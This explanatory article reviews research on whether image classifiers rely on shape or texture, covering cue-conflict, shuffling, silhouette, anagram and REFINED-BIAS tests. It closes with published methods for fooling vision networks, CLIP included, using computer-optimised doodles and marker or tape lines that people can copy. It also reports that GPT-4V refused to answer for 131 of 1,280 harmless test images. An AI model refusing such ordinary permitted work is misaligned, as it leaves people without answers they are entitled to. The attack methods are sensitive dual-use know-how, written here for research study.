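From AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the classifier identified shape correctly 77.9% of the time and texture 65.6% of the time. From ResNet-50, just before its final pooling step, it identified shape 66.2% of the time and texture 80.9% of the time. In both networks, shape was harder to recover from later layers.

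The later stages of these CNNs therefore mostly don't do what Jagadeesh and Gardner suggest a later stage does in people. The information the classifier recovered might not be about global shape, since a classifier could also identify many of the objects from a single part, such as a wheel or an ear.

### Scores since 2019

The four networks in the original experiment date from 2012 to 2015. Some later kinds of network score much higher, but it is often hard to tell which of their differences explains the increase.

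*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that ViTs rely on shape more than CNNs do, and evidence that training on images paired with text raises the shape scores of ViTs further but not those of CNNs. The best-known system trained this way is CLIP, which learned to match pictures from the web to their captions. It classifies an image by finding the category name that fits it best. One large version, CLIP ViT-L/14, has a shape score of about 60%.

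CLIP differs from the original ResNet-50 in its architecture, amount of training data and learning from captions, so its score does not show how much each difference contributes. Training on more photographs alone is probably not enough, given the result for Open Images.

According to Gavrikov and colleagues, the only networks known to reach the human level at the time were **generative classifiers**, which are image generators used to classify images. In one common method, a program adds noise to the test image and has the generator remove it several times, each time with a different category name as the prompt. The program then chooses the name that gave the most accurate restoration.

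Generators also differ from ordinary classifiers in size, architecture and training data. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, tried to isolate the effect of learning to model images. They trained a series of networks with one architecture and one dataset, using an objective based on

log *p*(*x*, *y*) = log *p*(*y* | *x*) + log *p*(*x*)

where *x* is the image and *y* its label. The first term on the right rewards the network for giving the correct label, as in ordinary training. The second rewards it for assigning a high probability to images like those in the training set. A setting called α controls the balance, from labels alone at 0 to images alone at 1.

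The shape-bias score rose steadily with α, and the best mixed networks scored close to 70%. Chang Ortega and colleagues left out the network with α = 1 because it had never learned to categorise, so its score would be unreliable. They suggest that a network can often label a picture correctly from a patch of fur, but needs to represent how a whole cat fits together to tell a plausible picture from an implausible one.

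They also describe a simpler possible explanation for the generators' high scores. Earlier in 2026, Max Wolff and colleagues partly reproduced the generators' advantage by blurring images before feeding them to an ordinary classifier. Blurring removes fine texture before it removes large outlines, so a network could score higher because it has less texture to use, without getting any better at recognising objects. The effect of blur in Hermann and colleagues' training experiments is consistent with this explanation.

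### Vision-language models and the wording of the prompt

A vision-language model combines an image network, often CLIP, with a large language model, so that people can ask questions about a picture. Gavrikov and colleagues tested such models on the cue-conflict images in two ways. In one test, the model picked the best description from the 16 categories, listed as options A to P. In the other, it wrote a short caption, and a separate program matched the caption to the closest category.

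On the multiple-choice test, scores ranged from 47.9% for GPT-4V to 73.8% for a version of InstructBLIP. GPT-4V refused to answer for 131 of the 1,280 images, but these refusals do not directly affect its score. Models that could do both tests averaged 61.6% with multiple choice and 63.9% with captions. The size of the language model made no consistent difference. In the LLaVA-NeXT family, for instance, the score fell from 59.2% to 56.0% as the language model grew from 7 to 34 billion parameters. All these systems date from 2023 or early 2024, so their scores may not apply to the much more capable models of 2026.

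The language model affects whether the complete system answers by shape or by texture. Gavrikov and colleagues found that complete systems scored between 9.5 points lower and 7.4 points higher than their image networks alone. In three models they examined more closely, the image network passed on information about both cues, but the language model assigned nearly all the probability to one answer. In one of these, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and the texture were the two most likely answers for only 17.7% of the images.

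The wording of the question can also shift the balance. Gavrikov and colleagues replaced the neutral question with an instruction to identify the "primary shape" or the "primary texture". They also had another language model repeatedly write new prompts, using the resulting scores as feedback. With the best of these prompts, InternVL-Chat 1.1's score ranged from 49% to 72%, while its overall accuracy hardly changed.

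Its score with the neutral question was 68.3%, so nearly all of this range is on the texture side of that score. People's scores fell by a similar amount, from 96% to about 70%, when they were told to name the texture. But the search for prompts used the same images as the final test, so the range might be narrower on new images.

These are the main later scores beside the human figure:

| Recogniser | Source of score | Score |
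|---|---|---|
| People, neutral instructions | Geirhos and colleagues | 95.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Gavrikov and colleagues | about 60% |
| Vision-language models, multiple choice | Gavrikov and colleagues | 47.9–73.8% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1, different prompts | Gavrikov and colleagues | 49–72% |
| Best mixed networks, 2026 | Chang Ortega and colleagues | close to 70% |

Except for generative classifiers, these systems still name images by shape much less often than people do. But most name more images by shape than by texture, so the claim that image-recognition networks favour texture is too broad if it includes every kind of network. It fits the standard ImageNet-trained CNNs in the original experiment much better.

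### What winning a conflict means

The cue-conflict test shows whether a network classifies an image by shape or by texture when the two indicate different categories, but it cannot show how much the network depends on either cue in an ordinary photograph, where both indicate the same category.

Suppose a network adds up evidence for each category. A cat's shape adds 6 points for "cat", fur adds 7 points for "cat", and elephant skin adds 7 points for "elephant". The network would classify the cat with elephant skin as "elephant", by 7 points to 6. If texture outweighed shape in the other categories too, its shape-bias score would be 0%. Yet it would still recognise a cat in an ordinary photograph with the fur removed, because the shape would add 6 points for "cat" and nothing would add points for another category.

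If the shape were worth 8 points instead of 6, the score would jump from 0% to 100%, although the network would have changed only a little. Real networks vary from image to image, so their scores change more gradually, but the same problem applies. Burgert and colleagues argue more generally that a network may follow one cue over another because that cue is more conspicuous in the picture, not because the network depends on it more. They add that style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, which gives texture an advantage.

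The score also doesn't measure how often a network recognises either cue. When Kim and colleagues took the top answer of ImageNet-trained CNNs from all 1,000 ImageNet labels, rather than only the test's categories, it matched the shape in an average of only 4% of the images and the texture in 21%.

A high score also does not show that a network computes anything like a skeleton. An answer counts as "shape" whether the network used the arrangement of a cat's body and legs or only the pointed tip of one ear. The 16 categories differ both in their small parts and in their overall arrangement, so the test cannot separate local shape from global shape.

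A cue-conflict test counts matching by surface form and matching by skeleton as shape responses, so it cannot show which one a network uses. Ayzenberg and Lourenco's infant study included a ResNet-50 trained on altered textures, a kind of training that raises the shape-bias score. On the study's second set of objects, this network matched surface forms rather than skeletons.

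## Tests that remove or isolate one cue

Researchers have looked more closely at the cue-conflict images themselves, and have also built tests that weaken one cue or show it alone.

### Objections to the images

The texture in the background of cue-conflict images seems to give texture an advantage, as Burgert and colleagues argue. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* tested 86 networks on versions of the images without background texture. Shape-bias scores, adjusted for accuracy, rose substantially, although the networks and the objects were the same. For ordinary networks, the increase was about as large as the increase from training on stylised pictures.

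The textures in cue-conflict images also seem to contain some shape. To test for this, Kim and colleagues compared networks' accuracy on cue-conflict images, category by category, with their accuracy on two kinds of shape picture, silhouettes for global shape and edge drawings for local shape. Accuracy at naming the cue-conflict shapes rose and fell mainly with accuracy on the edge drawings, not the silhouettes. Accuracy at naming the textures was also correlated with accuracy on the shape pictures, which should not happen if the textures contained no shape. The cue-conflict test may therefore compare local shape with a mixture of texture and local shape.

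People find many of the textures hard to identify. Kim and colleagues showed 22 people three ordinary pictures from each category, then asked them to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. The participants named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. They also agreed with one another less about the textures. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures.

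This mostly weakens the human results in the original comparison, because people can't choose a texture they can't identify. It affects the network results less, because Geirhos and colleagues kept only source pictures that all four networks classified correctly.

Burgert and colleagues also object that people answered by clicking icons that looked like silhouettes of the categories. Someone unsure about an image might pick the icon closest to its outline. This is plausible, but Burgert and colleagues did not repeat the cue-conflict test without icons, so they can't say how large the effect is.

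### What the ratio leaves out

Kim and colleagues point out that the shape-bias score is a ratio, so a network that names 8% of the images by shape and 2% by texture scores 80%, the same as one that names 80% by shape and 20% by texture. The second network recognises each cue ten times as often.

A higher shape-bias score can be misleading. In tests by Kim and colleagues, a standard ResNet-50 had a shape-bias score of 22.2%, while one trained on very strong adversarial examples with their correct labels scored 73.8%. On contours alone, however, the standard network scored 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the adversarially trained one scored only 0.43. Similarly, storing a ResNet's internal numbers with less precision raised its shape-bias score but made it less accurate.

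Another complaint is that the test accepts only answers from a fixed list of categories. If a network's first choice for a picture is "rabbit", which is not on the list, and its second is "cat", which is, the test counts its answer as "cat". Kim and colleagues argue that this gives the network credit for recognising a cat when it did not. But for the standard ResNet-50, allowing all 1,000 labels lowered the shape-bias score only from 22.2% to just under 20%. The restriction exaggerates how well networks recognise these images, though it has little effect on the balance between shape and texture, at least for this network.

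### Weakening one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues avoided conflicts between cues altogether. They weakened one cue in an ordinary photograph and measured how much accuracy people and networks lost. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with great confidence, and made four altered versions of each:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the photograph into a 3×3 grid of squares and shuffled them.
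- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6×6 grid.
- To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. It smooths a cat's fur but mostly leaves the edge between the cat and the carpet, where the colours differ.
- To remove colour, they converted the photograph to greyscale.

Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of visual noise. People then clicked a category or a button marked "not clear". The categories were written as words to avoid the problem with icons. Twelve networks classified the same pictures. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and five of the networks kept.

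| Recogniser | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy with much of the texture removed, but lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy after the 6×6 shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude from this result that CNNs depend mainly on local shape.

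They also conclude that this dependence is not built into CNNs, because the modern ResNet-50 has the same architecture and did much better after longer training on more heavily altered photographs. But modern training was not enough for MobileNetV3, another CNN.

In a further test on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, the network kept an average of 62% of its accuracy with smoothed texture and 24% after the 6×6 shuffle. It depended more on local shape than on texture in 88% of the categories. It depended unusually little on local shape for categories such as zebra, corn, spider's web and stone wall, which all have a distinctive repeating pattern.

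The cues a network uses also depend at least partly on which cues are useful in its training images. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on aerial and satellite images, smoothing the texture hurt performance much more, probably because fields and housing estates look like patterns from above. ResNet-50s trained on medical images depended more on colour.

### How fair is the comparison?

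The shuffle was stronger than the filter. Burgert and colleagues measured texture by the fine variation in brightness that remained, and shape by how closely the edges matched those in the original. The bilateral filter left 52% of the texture, but the 6×6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. The shuffle would therefore be expected to do more damage, so one cannot conclude from the figures of 80% and 28% that local shape matters more to the network than texture.

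Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods reduce a cue without eliminating it, and that no method can isolate one perfectly. Kim and colleagues similarly criticize the test for not fully accounting for fine texture. Comparing people and networks on the same altered pictures is safer. When texture was smoothed, the standard ResNet-50 lost 20% of its accuracy and people lost 2%, so the network probably depends on texture more than people do. Some of that difference could come from the network's trouble with any unfamiliar kind of picture.

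Shuffling also adds a grid of artificial edges. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied only the borders between the squares from a shuffled picture onto the original photograph. With an 8×8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 0.54 with these lines alone and 0.07 with real shuffling. ConvNeXtV2, a recent CNN, scored 0.91 with the lines and 0.35 with shuffling. Shuffling clearly does more than add lines, as Burgert and colleagues conclude. But the lines alone greatly lowered the standard ResNet-50's score, even though nearly all of the photograph was still in place.

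Some of the modern ResNet-50's improvement may come from having trained on patchy pictures with artificial borders. Its training included CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another. Burgert and colleagues list this kind of similarity between training and test among their limitations.

The networks' results also depend on a strict scoring rule. An answer counted as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 50%. When Burgert and colleagues accepted the network's top answer instead, the standard ResNet-50's result on the 6×6 shuffle rose from 28% to 36%, still far below the human figure.

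### Does shuffling remove local or global shape?

Burgert and colleagues treat the 3×3 shuffle as a test of global shape and the 6×6 shuffle as a test of local shape, but both destroy the arrangement of the whole object. The two shuffles differ in the size of the pieces they leave intact.

In a photograph 224 pixels wide, each square of a 3×3 grid is about 75 pixels wide, large enough to contain a cat's whole head. People can recognise a cat from its head, so their 97% shows that they can do without global shape when they have a large, distinctive part. It does not show that they ignore global shape in an intact photograph, and the same applies to the networks' results.

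The squares of a 6×6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, which is enough for the tip of an ear or a short stretch of contour, so some local shape survives this shuffle. The shuffle mainly breaks up medium-sized parts, such as heads and wheels, and any contour that crosses a border between squares.

Brendel and Bethge's BagNet ignores the positions of its squares, so moving the pieces would hardly affect the 33-pixel version, except where its squares straddle the new borders. Brendel and Bethge argued that ordinary CNNs make decisions in a similar way. But the standard ResNet-50's large loss suggests that it also uses structures bigger than BagNet's squares, although the artificial lines account for some of the loss. "Local shape" may therefore be too narrow a name, because the network also seems to depend on whole parts of objects. The experiment does not show whether it uses the arrangement of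 those parts.

### Silhouettes and rearranged parts

Silhouettes remove texture more thoroughly than a filter. In *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) tested three CNNs on drawings of 61 common objects. The networks named about 80 to 90% of the colour drawings correctly. Accuracy fell by about 15% for greyscale drawings and by a further 30% for silhouettes, but stayed well above chance.

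People were also worse at silhouettes than at colour drawings, but they still did about 20% better than the networks. The comparison probably favoured the networks, because they chose from 61 names while people chose from 657. Some of the networks' mistakes were understandable, such as "grasshopper" for a bee, but others were not, such as "whistle" for a lion.

Kubilius and colleagues then tested whether networks represent shapes as similar when people judge them similar. They used nine invented objects, each of which was tall, square or wide, and spiky, smooth or made of cube-like blocks. People group these objects by surface features, so a tall spiky object seems more like a wide spiky object than like a tall smooth one. The later layers of the CNNs grouped them the same way, while simpler models that compared pixels or edges grouped them by overall proportions. The networks also predicted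 people's similarity judgments for letters from six invented alphabets, about as well as the noise in those judgments allowed.

In another experiment, Kubilius and colleagues tested the non-accidental properties from Biederman's theory with 22 sets of three simple solids. In each set, the second solid differed from the first in a non-accidental property, and the third differed from the first in an ordinary measurement such as length. The third solid differed from the first at least as much as the second did when measured by pixels or edges. People nevertheless see the non-accidental change as larger, and the networks' responses agreed with people more often than chance would predict. The networks tended to err when a straight main axis became curved, which is a change in the skeleton that people notice reliably.

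Kubilius and colleagues concluded that networks trained on photographs develop a human-like sensitivity to shape. Two years later, Baker and colleagues seemed to contradict this in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. They found that networks could name some silhouettes but failed on outline drawings and glass figurines.

In their last experiment, Baker and colleagues rearranged the parts of silhouettes, which kept the local contours but disrupted the global shape. People's accuracy fell to 28%, but the networks gave the same labels as for the intact silhouettes. Baker and colleagues then altered the contours locally and kept the global shape. The networks could no longer classify the objects. People had no difficulty, as one would expect if they used pruned skeletons.

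The two studies are compatible if the networks were sensitive mostly to local shape. A silhouette has no texture, but it still has local features such as ear tips, claws and corners. Spikes and cube-like blocks are also local features, and in the experiment with invented objects, overall proportions mattered less for both people and networks. The networks did make human-like similarity judgments, but they could have done so without representing how an object's parts are arranged.

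### Two animals from sixteen squares

Rearranging a silhouette produces an odd object with no correct name, so it is hard to say how a good recogniser should label it. The anagram test avoids this problem by using pairs of pictures that each show a recognisable animal. Both pictures in a pair are made from the same 16 squares, which might form a wolf in one and an elephant in the other.

An image generator makes the pairs by starting with random noise and adjusting it step by step. At each step, it estimates how to make the picture look more like a wolf. It then rearranges the squares, estimates how to make the result look more like an elephant, and puts the squares back. It adjusts the picture using a combination of the two estimates. By the end, the same squares form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

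The test has 72 pairs and nine kinds of animal. The configural shape score is the share of pairs in which the network names both animals correctly:

configural shape score = pairs with both animals right ÷ all pairs

Random guessing would score 1/9 × 1/9, or about 1.2%. A network that ignored the arrangement completely would give the same answer to both pictures and score zero. Unlike the shape-bias score, this score does not rise just because a network gets worse at recognising texture.

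The 86 networks varied enormously, as these examples show:

| Network | Training | Configural shape score |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel squares | Labels | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Labels | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images paired with text | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Images paired with text | 77.8% |

The labels-only ViT-B/16 and the SigLIP ViT-B/16 have nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet (76.4% and 75.0%), but SigLIP solved more than three times as many pairs. Accuracy on photographs is therefore a poor guide to whether a network can use the arrangement of parts. The best networks came close to the human score. People saw each picture for 750 milliseconds and chose from nine icons, so Burgert and colleagues' objection to icons could apply here too.

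Training on stylised pictures and adversarial training both greatly raised the shape-bias score but had little or no effect on the configural shape score. The two scores correlated at 0.64 across all the networks, so each explains only about 41% of the variance in the other. A high shape-bias score is therefore weak evidence that a network uses global shape.

Rearranging the squares creates new patterns where they meet, and a network might recognise an animal from these seams alone. BagNets can detect the seams but nothing farther away, and they solved hardly any pairs, which helps to rule out this shortcut.

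The researchers also tested whether the networks use arrangement internally. In DINOv2, they limited self-attention in one layer at a time so that each patch could exchange information only with patches one or two steps away. Doing this in a middle layer sharply reduced the score. Blocking exchanges with nearby patches while keeping those with distant ones made little difference. The labels-only ViT depended less on exchanges between distant patches, although its architecture allows them.

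A network trained only on photographs may also score low because the pictures, which look like black paintings on a grey background, are in an unfamiliar style. SigLIP and EVA-CLIP learned from much more varied pictures. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* partly answers this objection by comparing the networks' internal responses, which does not require them to name anything. In every layer of ResNet-50, two pictures made from the same squares produced more similar responses than two pictures of the same animal made from different squares. In the later layers of EVA-CLIP, the opposite was true.

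The test is also small, using nine animals and only pictures that one generator could produce. It covers whole animals, and the researchers say it does not test how a network builds an object from its parts.

### Measuring each cue alone

Kim and colleagues built REFINED-BIAS, a benchmark of 6,000 images that measures shape and texture separately. The shape images are white contours on a black background, from ten categories with distinctive forms, such as hourglass and iPod. The texture images are rearranged patches from inside the object, from ten categories with distinctive surfaces, such as strawberry and cheetah. In tests with 66 people, accuracy was 99% for shape (kappa 0.98) and 87% for texture (kappa 0.80), so these images are much clearer than the cue-conflict images.

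A network ranks all 1,000 ImageNet labels for each image. Its sensitivity to a cue is

sensitivity = (1/*N*) × Σ 1/*r*ᵢ

where *N* is the number of images and *r*ᵢ is the rank of the correct label for image *i*. For example, if the correct label comes first, second and hundredth for three images, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01) ÷ 3, or about 0.50. The network gets some credit for a near miss, which ordinary accuracy would count as a complete failure.

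| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel squares | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel squares | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| AlexNet | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| VGG-16 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| ViT-B | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Swin-B (a later kind of ViT) | 0.80 | 0.75 |

By this measure, the standard ResNet-50 recognises shape and texture about equally well. Modern training improved both, especially shape. Yet the modern network's shape-bias score on the cue-conflict test was 20.5%, slightly below the standard network's 22.2%, so that test did not detect the improvement.

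Among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, those more sensitive to shape or to texture tended to be more accurate on ordinary photographs, which fits the fact that both cues are useful in most photographs. Among CNNs with different architectures, those whose units respond to larger areas of the image tended to be more sensitive to shape (a rank correlation of 0.94) and less sensitive to texture. Kim and colleagues suggest that responding to larger areas helps a network put contours together, but they accept that a correlation cannot prove this.

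The benchmark also has weaknesses. Its contours contain both local and global shape, so a high shape sensitivity could come from either. The two cues also come from different categories, so the balance between them depends on which categories Kim and colleagues chose. They judged the benchmark partly by whether it gave the results they expected, such as a stronger preference for shape after training meant to encourage it. It showed that effect for all four kinds of training they expected to favour shape, but none of the four effects was statistically significant when they used less distinctive categories. The sensitivities are useful for comparing networks on the same images, but they don't measure how much a network depends on each cue in photographs of other things.

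### Which networks come close to people?

The evidence supports a weaker version of the original claim about texture. A standard ImageNet-trained CNN tends to classify cue-conflict images by texture rather than shape, and smoothing an image's texture reduces its accuracy more than people's. But it can also recognise many objects from their contours alone, so it does not rely only on texture. It differs most clearly from people in its use of global shape. It solved few anagrams, and rearranging a silhouette affected people far more than it affected the CNNs of 2018.

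How close a network comes to people depends on the test. The ViT and the modern ResNet-50 were fairly close to people in Burgert and colleagues' experiment, where a recogniser can succeed using whatever large parts survive. In the anagram test, which removes that option, a ViT trained only on labels was much closer to ResNet-50 than to people. The ViTs in the two studies had different training, but the result suggests that self-attention alone is not enough to bring a network close to people on this test.

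Networks trained on images paired with text came close to people in both experiments. CLIP kept about as much accuracy as people after every change to the photographs, and SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, which were trained in a similar way, were among the best at anagrams. Like people, these networks seem able to use either the parts or their arrangement, depending on which is available. DINOv2 also did well on anagrams after learning from images alone, so text is not essential. All of these networks learned from very large collections of pictures, so the amount and variety of data may matter as much as the type of training.

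None of these tests shows whether the best networks use anything like a shape skeleton. A wolf and an elephant differ in both their axes and their outlines, so a network could tell them apart by either.

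## Experiments in which drawn strokes fool a network

A stroke attack adds lines to a picture, whereas most of the tests so far change the object itself, for example by replacing its surface or rearranging its parts. A few thin lines drawn over a cat can change a network's answer, even though most of the fur and nearly all of the outline remain visible.

### How a computer finds a doodle

Nara and Matsui wanted strokes that a person could copy by hand. They built each doodle from one or three black Bézier curves, 1.5 pixels wide, on a picture 224 pixels wide. A Bézier curve is a smooth line whose path depends on a few control points. With four points, as here, the curve is

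*B*(*t*) = (1 − *t*)³*P*₁ + 3(1 − *t*)²*t* *P*₂ + 3(1 − *t*)*t*² *P*₃ + *t*³*P*₄

where *t* runs from 0 at one end of the curve to 1 at the other. For example, if the points are (0, 0), (0, 80), (80, 80) and (80, 0), the curve starts at the first, ends at the last and passes through (40, 60) halfway along. The two middle points pull the curve towards them, but it doesn't pass through them. Eight numbers therefore describe a whole stroke.

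The program starts with random curves. It has full access to the network's weights, so it can calculate how moving each control point slightly would change the probability of the correct category. Ordinary drawing software would not allow this calculation, so Nara and Matsui used a differentiable rasteriser, which turns curves into pixels and lets the program trace each pixel's effect back to the control points. The program then moves the points in the direction that lowers the probability, and repeats this up to 10,000 times.

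Nobody can copy a curve exactly to the pixel. In each round, the program therefore draws the doodle ten times, each time slightly shifted, turned or stretched at random, and calculates

loss = Σ log *p* + α × *A*

where *p* is the network's probability for the correct category in one of the ten drawings, *A* is the share of the picture that the doodle covers, and α is a weight, set to 1. A lower loss is better for the attacker. The program leaves out the second term at first. It tests the doodle on ten new random versions after each round, and a doodle succeeds only if the network is wrong about all ten. After the first success, the program includes the penalty for size and keeps the smallest doodle that works. Nara and Matsui found that when they penalised size from the start, the search often failed to fool the network at all.

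The size penalty looks weak compared with the reward for making the network's error worse. Erasing a doodle that covered 5% of the picture would improve the loss by only 0.05, while lowering *p* by a tenth of its value in all ten drawings would improve it by about 1.

### How often the doodles worked

Nara and Matsui took their pictures from Caltech-101, which has 101 categories. They avoided ImageNet because many of its 1,000 categories are very similar, which makes it too easy to cause a misclassification. Caltech-101 has a little of the same problem, since it has separate categories for crayfish and lobster. For each network, they chose 400 pictures at random from those it classified correctly.

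Twenty people, aged 32 to 68, then copied the successful doodles freehand, mostly in Microsoft Paint. The percentages in brackets are shares of the 400 pictures.

| Network | Strokes | Drawn by computer | Copied by hand | Share of copies that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 64 (16%) | 52 (13%) | 81% |
| ResNet-50 | 3 | 247 (62%) | 208 (52%) | 84% |
| ViT-B/32 | 1 | 53 (13%) | 35 (9%) | 66% |
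| ViT-B/32 | 3 | 171 (43%) | 131 (33%) | 77% |

(The text of the paper describes 53 and 171 as hand copies that fooled ResNet-50, but its table lists them as computer-drawn doodles that fooled the ViT.)

Three strokes often fooled the network. For more than 80% of the pictures, the search found no single stroke that did, even though it ran for about 30 minutes, had full access to the network and could restart twice.

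The random shifts are probably why so many hand copies worked. In an earlier version of the study, Nara and Matsui used doodles of six strokes to attack CLIP, the network trained on images and captions. They took ten pictures of animals and tried to make CLIP mistake each one for each of the other nine, giving 90 cases. Without random shifts, 81 of the computer's doodles worked but only 23 of the hand copies did. With random shifts, the figures were 76 and 50. The copies were about equally inaccurate in both conditions, so the doodles must have become more tolerant of error. Their effect does not depend on a few exact pixels, which might not be true of an attack that makes faint changes all over a picture.

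The attack is much easier with more strokes and more categories. In another experiment in the earlier version, six strokes fooled a ResNet-50 on all 200 ImageNet pictures and CLIP on 199 of them, although these doodles were made without random shifts or a size penalty and nobody copied them. CLIP had done about as well as people on shuffled photographs in the tests by Burgert and colleagues, so doing well on that test does not protect a network from strokes.

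### Two networks with different training

The ViT was somewhat harder to fool than ResNet-50, but the networks differed in more than architecture. The ResNet-50 was pretrained with BYOL, a method that trains a network without labels to match altered copies of the same picture, and Nara and Matsui trained only its final layer on Caltech-101. The ViT was pretrained with ImageNet's labels, and they retrained all its layers. They also selected the 400 pictures separately for each network. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap between 62% and 43%.

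The result is also harder to connect with the debate about texture because the ResNet-50 in this experiment learned its features without labels. Geirhos and colleagues found a texture bias in a ResNet-50 trained with labels. Nara and Matsui did not measure which cues their networks used.

### Rules drawn from the doodles

Nara and Matsui hoped that readable strokes would reveal something about how a network classifies pictures. They looked through the successful doodles for patterns they could put into words, then drew new strokes on other pictures according to each rule. They describe three rules for ResNet-50:

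- Three small circles on a helicopter turn it into an airplane.
- One curve on a leopard's body turns it into a mayfly.
- One line on a wrench turns it into an umbrella.

The network classified the original picture as a helicopter with 99% confidence, but with the computer's three circles added, it classified the picture as an airplane with 92% confidence. Nara and Matsui show other helicopter pictures on which hand-drawn circles had the same effect.

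They don't say how many pictures they tried or how often a rule failed, so the rules may work reliably or only occasionally. They also chose the rules after looking at many doodles, and some patterns will look meaningful by chance. A better test would be to draw three circles on fifty new pictures of helicopters, and three short lines of the same total length on separate copies of those pictures. If the lines worked as well as the circles, the effect would have little to do with the circles' shape.

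Nara and Matsui ran some controls of this kind in the earlier version. They had found that CLIP mistook a bird for a butterfly if they drew two strokes on its head and a triangle containing two lines on its body. The rule also worked on three other birds in their examples. A plain sketch of a butterfly did not fool CLIP, and neither did the same doodle at two different angles or on other kinds of animal. The strokes therefore seem to work only in combination with the bird underneath.

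A further experiment supports this. When Nara and Matsui flipped the pictures and repeated the search, the program's sketched animals flipped too. If the bird faced left, so did the butterfly. Perhaps the bird's head and body serve as part of the butterfly. If so, CLIP is sensitive to where the strokes lie relative to the animal, at least in these cases, but the controls covered only a handful of pictures.

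Other doodles worked because of a better-known weakness in CLIP, which often responds to words in a picture. It may call an apple an iPod if the apple has a paper label reading "iPod". Many of the successful doodles resembled writing, and one that made CLIP label an elephant a dog could be read as the word "dog". The program had no instructions to write anything, but it found the letters because they raised the score for the wrong category. These errors come from training on captions and are weak evidence of how CLIP recognises an animal's shape.

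### The crab that became an ant

Nara and Matsui also used Grad-CAM, a method for estimating which regions of a picture contribute to a network's answer. It measures how much a category's score would rise if the values in each late feature map rose, weights each map by that amount, and adds the weighted maps to produce a coarse heat map of the picture.

In one example, ResNet-50 labelled a crab correctly, and the heat map highlighted the crab's lower left part. Strokes drawn across this part changed the label to "ant" and moved the highlighted area to one of the legs. Nara and Matsui explain that the strokes hid the part the network had been using, so it relied instead on the leg, which looks like an ant's. A network that depended on local shape might well make this error.

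The explanation is plausible but untested. Strokes 1.5 pixels wide can't cover much of a crab, so "hid" must mean that they disrupted the network's response to that part. Grad-CAM also shows the evidence for only one category at a time. If the first heat map is for "crab" and the second is for "ant", they could differ even if the strokes hid nothing. One check would be to paint over the lower left part in the background colour and see whether the network still answers "ant". Another would be to cover the leg in the doodled picture and see whether it stops answering "ant".

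Heat maps also gave some idea of why hand copies failed. In two examples of successful copies, the highlighted area was about the same in the computer's doodle and the copy. In many of the failures, the highlighted areas were very different. Nara and Matsui give no counts, and the heat map would be expected to change anyway when the network's answer changes.

### Straight lines and a marker pen

In *Human-Producible Adversarial Examples*, Khachaturov, Gao and colleagues (2023) tried to fool a classification version of YOLOv8, a widely used family of networks, by adding straight black lines to 500 ImageNet pictures. The lines, which they call adversarial tags, are about as thick as a whiteboard marker's. Every 100 steps, their program adds ten random lines and keeps those whose positions most influence the network's answer, until it reaches a chosen number of lines. It adjusts the lines between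 additions.

| Lines | Pictures whose label changed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15.2% |
| 4 | 54.8% |
| 9 | 81.8% |
| 12 | 87.8% |

One line fooled the network about as often as a one-stroke doodle, though the pictures and the number of categories differed. An attack counted as successful if it changed the network's top answer, even if the original answer had been wrong or had low confidence. In one published example, the top answer changed from "soccer ball" at 48.1% confidence to "football helmet" at 42.4%. Some new labels were close to the old ones, such as "chameleon" for a tree frog.

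During the search, the program can shift the ends of the lines at random and erase a quarter of the drawn pixels to make the lines easier to copy. To test whether this helped, Khachaturov and colleagues asked four people to copy lines onto printed pictures with a black marker, then scanned the pages and had the network classify them.

Only 65.9% of the unmarked pictures kept their original label after being printed and scanned. Khachaturov and colleagues excluded the rest from the analysis, along with any lines that had not changed the label on the computer. Among the remaining pictures, hand-drawn copies of the lines changed the label 77.8% of the time if the search for lines had allowed for human drawing error and 46.2% of the time if it had not.

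Drawings with fewer lines worked better on paper, the opposite of the result on the computer. With the error-tolerant search, all the copies with 3 to 7 lines changed the label, compared with 68.4% of those with 8 to 12 lines. Khachaturov and colleagues suggest this is because people find it hard to copy many lines accurately. However, the groups were small. The published percentages would fit 27 drawings in total, only 8 of them with 3 to 7 lines.

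### Lines that do not touch the object

In their last experiment, Khachaturov and colleagues placed the lines around a paper cup instead of on it. The network had given the unmarked scene the slightly inaccurate label "beer glass" with 87% probability. Four people used black tape to copy the program's designs beside the cup. All the copies changed the label, usually to "bucket" or "paintbrush".

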